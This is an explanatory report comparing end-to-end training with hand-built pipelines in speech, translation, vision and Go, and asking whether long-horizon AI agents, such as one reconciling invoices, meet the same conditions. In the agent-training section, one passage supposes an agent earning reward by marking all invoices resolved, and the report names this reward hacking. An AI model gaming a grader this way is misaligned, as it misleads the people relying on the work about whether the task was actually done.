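# Why end-to-end learning won in speech, translation, vision and board games, and whether AI agents meet the same conditions

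## The earlier takeovers and the case for expecting the same of agents

End-to-end training adjusts a single machine learning model on the final result of a task. The older approach, a pipeline, is a series of separately designed stages, each passing its output to the next. Between about 2012 and 2020, end-to-end systems replaced pipelines as the best performers in speech recognition, translation, image recognition and board games. This report calls that change in each field a takeover. AI agents work through long tasks using tools such as search engines and databases, and most of them run inside hand-written code that resembles the old pipelines. Many researchers expect a takeover there too. They argue largely by analogy, so their case depends heavily on how closely agent tasks resemble the tasks in the earlier fields.

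### One speech recogniser, built two ways

A classical speech recogniser transcribes a recording of "their payment is late" in stages. The first stage cuts the audio into short segments and detects the phonemes in them, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. The second assembles the phonemes into words with a pronouncing dictionary, which can't separate "their" from "there" because they sound alike. The third chooses "their" using statistics on which words tend to follow which. *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (Jang, 2021) describes these stages as separate software modules with distinct inputs and outputs, some of which may themselves involve machine learning. Pipelines could therefore learn too, but engineers tune the phoneme stage on phonemes, and a change that improves its score may not improve the transcript. The later stages also never receive the audio,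 so if the first stage mistakes a "p" for a "b", they can't check the sound to correct it. Good pipelines reduced this problem by passing on several ranked guesses.

The end-to-end recogniser is one neural network that turns audio into text. It learns from paired examples, each an input with its correct output, here a recording and its transcript. For each pair, the training procedure compares the network's text with the transcript, calculates how much each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often many millions) contributed to the difference, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. Nobody supplies a list of phonemes, though the network may form something like them internally. More training has to make up for the missing knowledge of phonetics, and Jang's claim that such systems vastly outperform pipelines comes with the proviso "with a lot of data and compute".

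*Recent developments in embodied AI* (Memisevic, 2025), a conference talk from Qualcomm's AI research group, dates the change to 2010 for speech, 2012 for object recognition and 2014 for translation. Those years fit the arrival of neural networks better than the end of pipelines. In speech, the networks of around 2010 replaced only the acoustic stage, and single networks from audio to text didn't catch up with the best pipelines until towards the end of the decade. The change was faster in vision. A convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters across a whole picture, won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest by a wide margin in 2012, and hand-designed features soon disappeared from the leading systems. In translation, single networks that translate whole sentences appeared in 2014, and Google began moving its public service to one in late 2016.

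In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed it in 2017 without learning from any human games. Training had replaced human knowledge of Go, but AlphaGo Zero still used a hand-written search procedure to try out promising continuations before each move.

### Agents, scaffolds and a quarter's invoices

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) wrote in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* that researchers had not agreed on what an agent is. For this comparison, an agent is best defined as a model that acts through tools over many steps and sees the results before it acts again.

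Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reconcile last quarter's invoices and write to the suppliers. The agent has to find the invoices in the accounting software and in email attachments, match each to an order and a bank payment, decide which discrepancies matter, and write the letters. In an open-ended task like this one, nobody has fixed the steps in advance, and often nobody has fixed the measure of success either. The manager hasn't said, for example, whether a difference of two euros deserves a letter. A task's horizon is its length, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. This one might take a bookkeeper two days.

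Most developers would put a scaffold, also called a harness, around the model for this job. This is hand-written code that manages a model's prompts, tools, memory and order of steps. It might call the model once per invoice to extract the amount, apply a fixed matching rule, keep the unresolved items in a file, and call the model again to fill in a letter template. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, writes such an agent as *a* = *f*(π_θ). Here π_θ is the model's policy, its way of choosing an action given what it has seen, with parameters θ; *f* is the handcrafted logic that constrains and alters the choice; and *a* is the resulting action. What the survey calls a model-native agent has no *f*, so the agent's policy is the model's policy. Real agents mostly fall between the two, partly because some program has to carry out the model's tool calls.

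Training for agents usually has two parts. Pretraining, the first stage, uses large amounts of data that carry no labels for the final task. In reinforcement learning the model then attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The attempts take place in an environment, the software in which an agent acts during training and which determines what each action does. A simulator is an environment that imitates a real setting and that developers can run and reset cheaply. The full record of one attempt, with everything the agent saw, did and received back, is a trajectory, and a grader (or verifier) scores it. The grader can be a program, a model or a person. Sang and colleagues write the aim as

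θ* = arg max_θ E_{τ∼π_θ}[R(τ)]

which means: find the parameters θ for which the trajectories τ that the model produces earn the highest score R on average. The formula puts no condition on how a trajectory earns its score. If the grader counts unresolved invoices, the agent can do well by marking all of them resolved, and this is reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

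Some of the agent's mistakes will be recoverable errors, which do little harm because later actions can repair them. A wrong figure in a draft spreadsheet is one example, but a letter that wrongly accuses a supplier of billing twice is much harder to take back.

### The argument from analogy

The best-known statement of the historical case is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), which describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the problem into the system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Later, progress plateaus and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way, and then a general method that can use far more computation wins. Sutton attributes this to researchers working as if the computation available to them were constant, when it grows enormously over slightly more than the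 length of a research project.

The same argument applies to the invoice example. The scaffold contains an engineer's idea of how a sensible person reconciles accounts, just as the phoneme stage contained a phonetician's idea of how people hear. It helps now because the model is weak. As models grow and developers train them directly on the outcome, the fixed matching rule limits the system, and removing it gives better results. Jang made the same analogy for robots in 2021, asking "it's worked for other domains, so why shouldn't it work for robotics?" He added that anyone who thinks robots are different ought to find out why, and he conceded that classical control still won on some tasks. Memisevic's talk extends the sequence from speech, object recognition and translation to a network that turns a stream of input into a stream of behaviour.

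Besides precedent, the case rests on an explanation of why hand-built agents fail, which Josh Tobin gave in Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin and Isa Fulford led OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and writes a report, and the podcast was recorded three weeks after its launch. At an earlier startup, Tobin had built agents as graphs of operations with language models at some of the nodes. This produced prototypes quickly, but they failed in real use for two reasons. The builders could not foresee every situation the model would face, and the models at the nodes had never been trained for the particular decisions they had to make. The invoice scaffold could fail for either reason. If a supplier changes its name mid-quarter and nobody wrote a branch for that, the matching rule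 reports all its later invoices as missing. Jang makes the same point about spreading jam on toast. The bread may be untoasted, the jar nearly empty or the last slice crust-side up, and a programmer who tries to cover every case ends up with a million lines of code.

This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is testimony from Fulford and Tobin, who were describing their own new product and offered no measured comparison with a scaffolded system built on the same model. Fulford also thought a hand-built graph made sense for a predictable workflow, and Tobin advised using human-written code to enforce hard rules, such as that the model must never touch a particular database.

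Sutton's essay supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. He never discusses end-to-end training. He recommends two methods, search and learning, and his first example, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, won by search with little learning. A scaffold that has the model attempt every invoice ten times and keeps the most common answer contains no bookkeeping knowledge and uses more computation to get better results. Sutton's argument therefore counts against the fixed matching rule but not against this kind of scaffold.

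Hu and colleagues start from the same history and conclude that scaffolds should be learned rather than abolished. In their method, one model writes the code for a new scaffold, tests it, adds it to an archive of earlier attempts and tries again. The scaffolds it found raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 14.4% over the hand-designed ones. However, the tests were short questions with checkable answers, which are quite different from two days of bookkeeping.

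People who build agents also disagree about this. Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, expect models to learn to manage their own context, the information they keep in view during a long task. Harrison Chase, in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, considers engineering that context fundamental, along with better models. Prime Intellect offers training environments and Chase's company, LangChain, offers agent frameworks, so each side is predicting demand for its own product.

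A more cautious reading of the history accepts all of these takeovers but still doubts the forecast for agents. For any task there is some level of data, model size and computation above which end-to-end training beats a structured system, at least on cases like those in training. Below that level the structured system usually wins, and the level is higher for harder tasks. As data, model size and computation grow, end-to-end training wins on one task after another. Meanwhile people build the newest models into new structured systems to attempt harder tasks, where those systems lead. For example, reading the total from an invoice once took a small pipeline and now takes one call to a model. Reconciling a quarter's accounts may go the same way, but by then people will be using structured systems to run the whole accounts department.

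On this view each scaffold is temporary, but people will keep building new ones as long as there are harder tasks to attempt. Computer vision gives this view some support. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (Brown University, 2026) says that Sutton's lesson has held in the field for some time and that end-to-end models may well absorb narrow robot tasks such as picking up and placing objects, but it calls complex long-horizon physical tasks "firmly out of reach".

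The cautious reading is weakest in treating difficulty as a single quantity. The invoice task might be hard because it is long, or because nobody has an easy way to score a letter to a supplier. More computation helps more readily with length than with scoring.

### Five conditions

Five features of the earlier fields distinguish these kinds of difficulty. Paired data provided many inputs, each with its correct output. A fixed interface kept the form of inputs and outputs the same from one case to the next. A cheap simulator let a system practise as often as its developers could pay for. An automatic score measured each output without a person's judgement. Finally, errors in training did no harm that anyone had to repair.

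In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published a similar list in *Science*, of criteria for telling which tasks suit machine learning. Carnegie Mellon University, where Mitchell worked, announced 21 criteria. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) counts eight key ones, beginning with a function that maps well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, and a summary at Brock University lists data second. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, says he looks for a problem with a vast space of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. AlphaFold, his laboratory's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had about 150,000 known structures to learn from, which he calls "just about enough". Hassabis does not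 ask how much harm a mistake does, perhaps because a lost game or a wrong guess at a protein does almost none. Two of the five conditions also have well-known advocates. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argue for data, and Jason Wei's "verifier's law" ties progress on a task to how easily people can check its results.

| Condition | Speech | Translation | Vision | Go | Invoices and letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
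| Paired data | Recordings with transcripts | Texts with human translations | Photographs with labels | Expert games at first, none from AlphaGo Zero on | Very few full records of the job |
| Fixed interface | Audio in, text out | Sentence in, sentence out | Pixels in, label out | Position in, legal move out | Software that differs between firms and changes |
| Cheap simulator | None | None | None | Exact: the rules of the game | Imperfect copies of the software; suppliers' replies hard to imitate |
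| Automatic score | Word errors against the transcript | Overlap with a human translation, a rough proxy | Right or wrong label | Win or loss | Sums checkable, letters a matter of judgement |
| Errors that cost little | A wrong word | A wrong sentence | A wrong label | A lost practice game | Drafts repairable, sent letters and payments often not |

The earlier fields did not all meet the five conditions in the same way. Speech, translation and vision had no simulator and little need for one, since a transcript does not change the next sound in the recording and there is nothing to practise against. Go had a perfect simulator and eventually needed no input-output pairs from humans. The first and third rows seem to describe two ways of getting a large supply of attempts with known results, which fits Hassabis's "data or a simulator".

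The remaining three rows held in all four fields, though translation's score was the weakest entry. The invoice task looks worst on these same rows. Sang and colleagues report much the same troubles for agents in general. Full trajectories cost too much for people to write by hand, a web page may change between visits, research reports have no verifiable answer to reward, and a small error in reading a screen can cascade until the whole task fails.

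Four successes cannot show which of the conditions a takeover requires, because nobody has compared them with a failure. Agents also start with more knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. A pretrained model has already seen many invoices, complaints and polite letters in its training text. Sang and colleagues argue that this prior knowledge makes reinforcement learning far more efficient, because the model's early attempts are sensible enough to be worth scoring. For the invoice task, that could make up for a good part of the missing pairs, but it helps much less with the problem that a letter cannot be taken back once it is sent.

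## How much paired data speech, translation and vision needed

Speech recognition and machine translation had a head start because people were already producing paired examples in the course of other work. The European Union translates its proceedings, and broadcasters caption their programmes. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, gave this as the reason why these two tasks had become the biggest successes of machine learning on language, although both are much harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic. Hardly anyone sorts documents or marks up the grammar of sentences in their ordinary work, so researchers who wanted examples of those tasks had to pay skilled annotators, who were slow and expensive and often disagreed with each other.

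But the systems the three Google researchers praised in 2009 were pipelines. A phrase-based translation system, the leading kind at the time, stored an enormous table of phrases with their likely translations. A separate language model, built by counting how often short word sequences occur, then picked the combination that read most naturally. Plentiful pairs therefore helped pipelines first, and can't explain on their own why end-to-end systems later won. The number of pairs also matters. Halevy and his co-authors suspected that many tasks have "a threshold of sufficient data". Their example was a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did badly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. End-to-end systems also have thresholds, and researchers have measured some of them.

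### Translation: two learning curves

The best-known measurement comes from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017). Koehn and Knowles trained three translation systems on 385.7 million words of English paired with their Spanish translations, then on half of that data, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024, or about 0.4 million words. The first system was a neural network trained end to end. The second was a phrase-based system whose language model was built from the Spanish half of the same pairs. The third was a phrase-based system with a much larger language model, built from 2 billion words. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

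| Paired data (English words) | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, big language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 12.1 million | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96.4 million | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 192.9 million | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

With the smallest data set, the neural system's output had nothing to do with its input. It turned a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. The phrase-based system makes less severe errors because it can always use the phrases it has stored. Across the ten doublings of the data, the phrase-based system gained a little over one BLEU point per doubling, while the neural system gained about three on average. Most of the neural system's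 gain came early, and by the last two doublings both systems were improving at about the same rate, with the neural system about two and a half points ahead.

Koehn and Knowles (2017) put the crossover between phrase-based and neural translation at about 15 million words. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, reproduced the same chart and read it as showing that the neural system wins only above 100 million words. The two papers were probably using different phrase-based systems as the baseline. The neural system passes the plain one between 12 and 24 million words, which fits the first figure, and the one with the big language model between 96 and 193 million, which fits the second. Sennrich and Zhang don't say which curve they meant, but they note that the 2017 comparison gave the language model extra data.

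With the big language model, the phrase-based system scored 28.6 from 24.1 million words of paired data. Without it, the same kind of system needed all 385.7 million words to reach about the same score. Unpaired Spanish text therefore helped about as much as a sixteenfold increase in paired data. The pipeline could use that text because one of its stages, the language model, was trained on Spanish alone. The neural network had no such stage and had to learn what good Spanish looks like from the pairs, so part of its apparent need for more pairs came from having no way to use other text.

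Sennrich and Zhang suspected another cause. The 2017 experiment had used the settings that people normally choose for large data sets, at every size. They took German–English transcripts of TED talks, about 3.2 million words, and cut them down by repeated halving to 100,000 words, a quarter of the smallest set in the earlier experiment. With settings close to those of 2017 the neural system scored 0.00 on that smallest set, against 15.87 for a phrase-based system. They then changed the training step by step:

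- Standard improvements from the intervening years, such as a better network design and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training so that it can't simply memorise), brought the score to 7.20.
- Cutting the vocabulary of word fragments from 14,000 to 2,000 brought it to 12.10. A network can't learn much about a fragment that it sees only a few times, and smaller fragments turn up more often.
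- Updating the network after smaller batches of text brought it to 12.40.
- Much heavier dropout, including hiding whole words at random, brought it to 15.87, exactly level with the pipeline.
- Further tuning of settings such as the learning rate brought it to 16.57.

A lead of 0.7 points between two bad translation systems doesn't matter much in practice. But on the full 3.2 million words, the same recipe scored 32.80, against 26.60 for the phrase-based system and 25.70 for the untuned network. On a Korean–English set of about 94,000 sentence pairs, it scored 10.37, against 6.57 for the phrase-based system and 2.93 for the untuned network. The phrase-based system beat the untuned network at every size tested, as Koehn and Knowles would have predicted, but the tuned network beat them both at every size. If the 2017 crossover was at 15 million words, two years of better technique had lowered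 it by a factor of at least 150, with no new data of any kind.

That count is slightly generous, since the languages and test sets differ. The phrase-based system in the later experiment also had no extra text for its language model. In 2017, extra text had raised the score by more than five points when paired data was scarce, and a similar gain would have put the phrase-based system ahead again at 100,000 words. Sennrich and Zhang answer that neural systems could by then also use text in only one language. One common way is to train a second system in the reverse direction, have it translate plain English into rough German, and treat the results as extra pairs. That is a fair point, but their experiment doesn't test which system would gain more from extra text.

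How much training text helps also depends on its subject. Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on five separate collections (law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles) and tested each system on all five. The neural system trained on medicine scored 39.4 on medicine and 3.9 on law, while the phrase-based system trained on the same text scored 43.5 and 10.2. The fourteen million words of medical text were therefore almost no help to the neural system in translating law. The neural system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." The phrase-based system's failures are easier to spot, because it tends to leave unfamiliar words in German.

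### Speech: the same recordings, different winners

The speech pipeline that lasted longest was the hybrid, in which a neural network replaced only the acoustic stage. Building one took a lot of manual work. In *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019) trained an older type of statistical model, used it to align the audio with the transcripts, and then trained the network on those alignments. They also had to choose how many categories of sound to distinguish. On the harder of their two test sets, the system got 15.9% of words wrong with about 9,000 categories, 10.0% with 12,000, and 12.3% with 20,000.

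The researchers, from RWTH Aachen University, compared their hybrid with an end-to-end system on LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of people reading audiobooks aloud with matching text. They measured word error rate, roughly the percentage of words a system gets wrong, on a test set of clean recordings and a harder one. With only 100 hours of training speech, a basic hybrid scored 5.8% on the clean set and 18.6% on the harder one, while a basic end-to-end system scored 14.7% and 40.8%. With all 960 hours, the hybrid scored 4.4% and 10.0%, and the end-to-end system 4.8% and 15.4%. On clean recordings, the extra speech removed two thirds of the end-to-end system's errors but only a quarter of the hybrid's.

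The comparison slightly favors the hybrid, because the basic hybrid had a language model and the basic end-to-end system didn't. But the hybrid still won at 960 hours when both used the researchers' strongest language models, with word error rates of 2.3% against 2.8% on the clean set and 5.0% against 9.3% on the harder one. From this evidence, someone in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that end-to-end speech recognition needed several thousand hours of transcribed speech to compete.

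That conclusion was already becoming outdated. In *SpecAugment*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2019) trained on the same 960 hours but hid random frequency bands and short stretches of time in each recording, so the network never saw quite the same example twice and could not memorise the training set. Their end-to-end system's error on the harder test set fell from 9.8% to 5.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best hybrid published up to then. Lüscher's hybrid then reached 5.0%. Park and colleagues wrote that masking turns over-fitting into under-fitting, which let them train a bigger network for longer, about 24 days.

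*Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* (Zeyer, Irie and colleagues, 2018) reported error rates of 8.3% for a hybrid system and 11.8% for its own end-to-end system on Switchboard, a set of about 300 hours of transcribed telephone calls. Within about a year, Park's group got 6.8% from an end-to-end system trained on the same 300 hours, so data that had been too little for an end-to-end system to match the hybrid was now enough for one to beat the hybrid's 2018 result.

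Masking also helped pipelines, but less. *The RWTH ASR System for TED-LIUM Release 2* (2020) describes a hybrid system for TED talks in which masking cut the error rate by 7%, from 9.8% to 9.1%, compared with 41% for the end-to-end system on LibriSpeech. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but a smaller gain makes sense. A hybrid has fewer ways to go wrong on small data because its dictionary already contains what an end-to-end network has to learn. The hybrid went on to reach an error rate of 5.6% on its test set, the best published result there at the time, so pipelines were still ahead on some data sets in 2020.

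End-to-end systems took a lasting lead on LibriSpeech in 2020. Some did it through better network design, with no extra audio. Conformer, which combines attention over the whole recording with small local filters, reached word error rates of 1.9% and 3.9% on the clean and harder test sets after training on the standard 960 hours. The bigger change came from recordings without transcripts. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used 53,200 hours of audiobook readings without their text. Its network converts audio into a sequence of vectors, one for about every 20 milliseconds. Pretraining hides about half of the sequence, in stretches of around 0.3 seconds, and the network has to pick the sound that belongs at each hidden position from among 100 others taken from the same recording. To do this well, it has to learn which sounds follow which, and what stays the same when different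 people make the same sound. The researchers added an output layer for letters and trained on transcribed speech only after this pretraining.

The table sets the results beside the earlier systems. All of these systems also used a language model trained on text.

| System | Transcribed speech | Untranscribed speech | Errors, clean set | Errors, harder set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid, Lüscher and colleagues | 960 hours | none | 2.3% | 5.0% |
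| End-to-end, Lüscher and colleagues | 960 hours | none | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| End-to-end with masking, Park and colleagues | 960 hours | none | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Conformer | 960 hours | none | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 hours | 53,200 hours | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100 hours | 53,200 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 10 hours | 53,200 hours | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 hour | 53,200 hours | 2.9% | 5.8% |
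| wav2vec 2.0 | 10 minutes | 53,200 hours | 4.8% | 8.2% |

With pretraining, ten hours of transcribed speech did about as well as the best hybrid system had done a year earlier with 960 hours. Ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 short recordings) was enough to beat the 960-hour end-to-end system of 2019 on the harder test set, though not on the clean one. Pretraining matters much less when transcripts are plentiful. Trained on all 960 hours without pretraining, the same network had word error rates of 2.1% on the clean set and 4.6% on the harder one. Pretraining on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audio lowered the clean-set rate by 0.3 points.

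The ten-minute result is a bit less remarkable than it sounds, because the text-trained language model made up for much of what the transcribed speech lacked. Ten minutes of speech contains perhaps 1,500 words, far too few to learn English spelling from. In a smaller version of the system, replacing a simple language model with a stronger one cut the error rate on the clean test set from 9.1% to 6.9%. The system therefore had large supplies of unpaired audio and text, and a tiny set of pairs to connect them. Methods have since improved. With the smaller network size, the same untranscribed audio and the simple language model, *data2vec* (2022) reports an error rate of 7.9% using ten minutes of transcribed speech, compared with 9.1% for wav2vec 2.0.

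OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, instead used far more pairs of worse quality. OpenAI gathered about 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts of some kind, roughly 700 times the size of LibriSpeech. Many of the transcripts were sloppy, and OpenAI filtered out the worst automatically. Without any training specific to the clean LibriSpeech set, Whisper got 2.5% of its words wrong, which is unremarkable beside the results in the table above, but across a wide range of other recordings it made about half as many errors as systems specialised on LibriSpeech. This is the 2009 argument again, since people caption videos for their own reasons, and with enough captions the mistakes in them matter less than their variety.

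### Vision: labels that somebody had to pay for

The 2009 argument fits vision badly, because labeling photographs with categories such as "Siberian husky" is not a routine job. Academics built the training set for the 2012 ImageNet contest, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, by paying crowd workers to check the labels. The winning convolutional network had a top-5 error of 15.3%, which is the share of photographs for which its five best guesses didn't include the right label. The runner-up, built on hand-designed features, had a top-5 error of 26.2%.

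The AlexNet paper reports that the network, which had 60 million parameters, over-fitted badly on 1.2 million labelled images without data augmentation and dropout. The augmentation took shifted patches of each image and their mirror images, which nominally multiplied the training set by 2,048. The labelled data was therefore large enough only with the help of techniques much like those that later made end-to-end translation and speech recognition work on small datasets. The usual account, in which end-to-end learning followed the arrival of large labelled datasets, leaves this out.

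In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Gupta (2017) credited the field's progress since 2012 to deeper models, more computing power and large labelled data sets, but noted that models had grown from 7 layers to 101 while the data sets had hardly grown. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Gupta, tested the effect of more data in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), using a Google collection of 300 million images. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. Accuracy on other vision tasks still improved, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in images brought about the same gain.

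Pretraining without labels did more to reduce the need for them. In 2020 Google researchers pretrained a network by showing it two copies of the same photograph, cropped and recoloured differently, and training it to match them. With labels for just 1% of ImageNet, about 13 photographs per category, the method produced a standard-sized network whose first guess was right 73.9% of the time. With 10% of the labels, it was right 77.5% of the time, more often than the same network trained in the ordinary way on all of them. Part of this came from using a much larger pretrained network to teach the smaller one, so the method needed fewer labels but more computation.

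A year later OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text people had posted with them. Given only the names of ImageNet's categories and none of its 1.2 million labelled photographs, it matched the accuracy of that same standard network trained on those photographs. Vision had pairs "in the wild" after all, as captions rather than labels, but until then hardly anyone had known how to use them at that scale.

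### Where a threshold comes from

One regularity helps explain why technique could be worth so much data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, reports that error follows a power law as the training set grows, in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech alike. Leaving aside the errors that no amount of data removes, the relation is approximately

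error ≈ α · m^(−β)

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the method, and β sets how quickly the error falls. Take β = 0.3, purely as an illustration. Halving the error by collecting data then takes about ten times as many examples. A change in training that halves the error on the data already in hand is worth the same tenfold increase, and a couple of such changes are worth a hundredfold. From the outside this looks like a task that suddenly needs much less data.

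A data threshold is therefore the amount of data at which an end-to-end system starts to beat a pipeline, and improving either system moves it. In translation, Koehn and Knowles raised it about eightfold by adding a big language model to the pipeline, and Sennrich and Zhang lowered it more than a hundredfold by tuning the network. The threshold was real for any one method in any one year. An end-to-end speech recognizer trained on 100 hours of transcribed speech with the ordinary methods of 2019 would have misheard 15% of clearly spoken words. But the threshold was a poor guide to how much data the task would need three years later, and most forecasts that neural methods needed too much data implicitly used it as one.

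Unpaired data reduces the need for paired data only if it is plentiful and of the right kind. These conditions matter more for the comparison with agents than the size of the gains. wav2vec 2.0 was pretrained on 53,200 hours of volunteers reading books aloud, and the LibriSpeech recordings it was tested on came from the same audiobook library. Baevski and colleagues point out that most of the world's nearly 7,000 languages don't have the thousands of hours of transcribed speech that systems then needed. Many don't have thousands of hours of recordings online either.

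Pretraining also left unusually little for the network to learn from paired data. A pretrained speech network already separates the sounds of the language, so it uses the transcripts mostly to learn which letters go with which sounds. The output layer had about 30 symbols. Similarly, a dozen labeled photographs can be enough for a network to learn which of the clusters it has already formed is called "husky". It's less obvious that a dozen examples would teach a model how a particular firm wants its invoices reconciled, because the internet has many finished invoices and letters to suppliers but very few records of the work in between.

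## What agent training uses in place of paired data

When the bookkeeper finishes the invoice job, the firm has corrected accounts and a folder of sent letters. It has no record of which emails she opened over the two days, which mismatch took an hour to explain, or why she let a two-euro difference go. The invoices and letters are a kind of paired data, but they are less useful for training than a recording and its transcript. A speech recogniser goes from recording to transcript in one pass, so the transcript can be used to correct everything the network does. An agent makes hundreds of choices between the invoices and the letters, and each choice affects what it sees next, so the letters alone give little guidance on which choices were good.

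*VideoAgentTrek* (2025), a project on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, describes a usable example as a picture of the screen paired with the exact action, including the coordinates of a click or the text typed. People translate parliamentary debates and caption videos in the normal course of work, but hardly anyone logs their clicks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) points out that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, while developers have to build most agent tasks from scratch. According to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, OpenAI was reported in January 2026 to be asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, which are also finished products rather than records of how they were made.

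In place of paired data, developers use pretraining, recordings of people at work, successful attempts by other models, and tasks that software generates in bulk. Two tests of professional work are now the usual way to measure how much these help.

### What GDPval and APEX measure

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on finished work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, which takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's product with the human's without being told which is which. The main score is how often they judge the model's product to be at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% in 2025, and Kourabi and Patel give about 71% for GPT-5.2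 a few months later.

A single GDPval comparison takes an expert grader over an hour, so researchers often use a checklist score or another rating scheme instead. As a result, GDPval scores from different papers are often not comparable. The test also leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people, and the invoice job needs all four.

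*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert labour. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 invented projects for five to ten days each, sending emails and drafting documents as they would for a client. This left an average of 166 files per project. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent has to solve using those files, and estimated that each would take a professional nearly two hours. Each task has about four criteria. The pass rate counts only attempts that meet every criterion, and the mean score gives partial credit. In January 2026 the best model passed 24.0% of tasks and had a mean score of 39.5%.

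Most APEX tasks (422 of 480) require only a message, such as one reporting a ratio recalculated from a valuation model. APEX therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find the right files and complete a calculation, while GDPval tests the quality of the finished product.

### Pretraining as a store of knowledge

Pretraining on ordinary text gives a model a rough knowledge of invoices and letters without any examples of the job. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents*, an October 2026 paper from Tencent and Fudan University, includes a test of how well a model can work with pretraining alone. The model was a base version of the open model Qwen3.5, which had not been through the later training that turns a model into an agent. It scored 45.5 out of 100 on a checklist version of GDPval. On APEX its mean score was 5.0, and it passed 0.6% of the tasks.

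The difference makes sense because about 87% of the checklist items concern whether the product covers the required content. Reading a great deal of text prepares a model well for that, but poorly for working through 166 files without losing track. The 45.5 figure may also slightly overstate the contribution of pretraining, because some developers include records of agents at work in early training.

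### Recordings of people at their computers

The most direct substitute for paired data is to record people doing the work. In *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators ran a program that captured the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and a description of the elements on the screen. A typical task produced thousands of mouse movements and key presses, which the researchers condensed into a shorter sequence of screens and actions. The AgentNet collection has 22,625 such tasks across three operating systems, according to *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

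*CUA-Suite* (2026) offers expert recordings of about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional programs. The recordings total about 55 hours, an average of 20 seconds per task. That is enough time to filter a column in a spreadsheet, but a GDPval task takes seven hours, so the recordings probably don't capture much work. They can teach a model how to operate accounting software, but they contain very little about how to reconcile a set of accounts. The total is also small next to the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, which was itself a modest dataset for speech recognition.

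Videos are much more plentiful. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) took screen recordings from the internet and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, somebody probably clicked on it. This produced 53,000 trajectories. As with the reverse translation of plain English into rough German, a model supplies the missing half of each pair. However, tutorials usually demonstrate a feature on a tidy file, and seldom show long, messy work such as sorting out a supplier's inconsistent invoice numbers.

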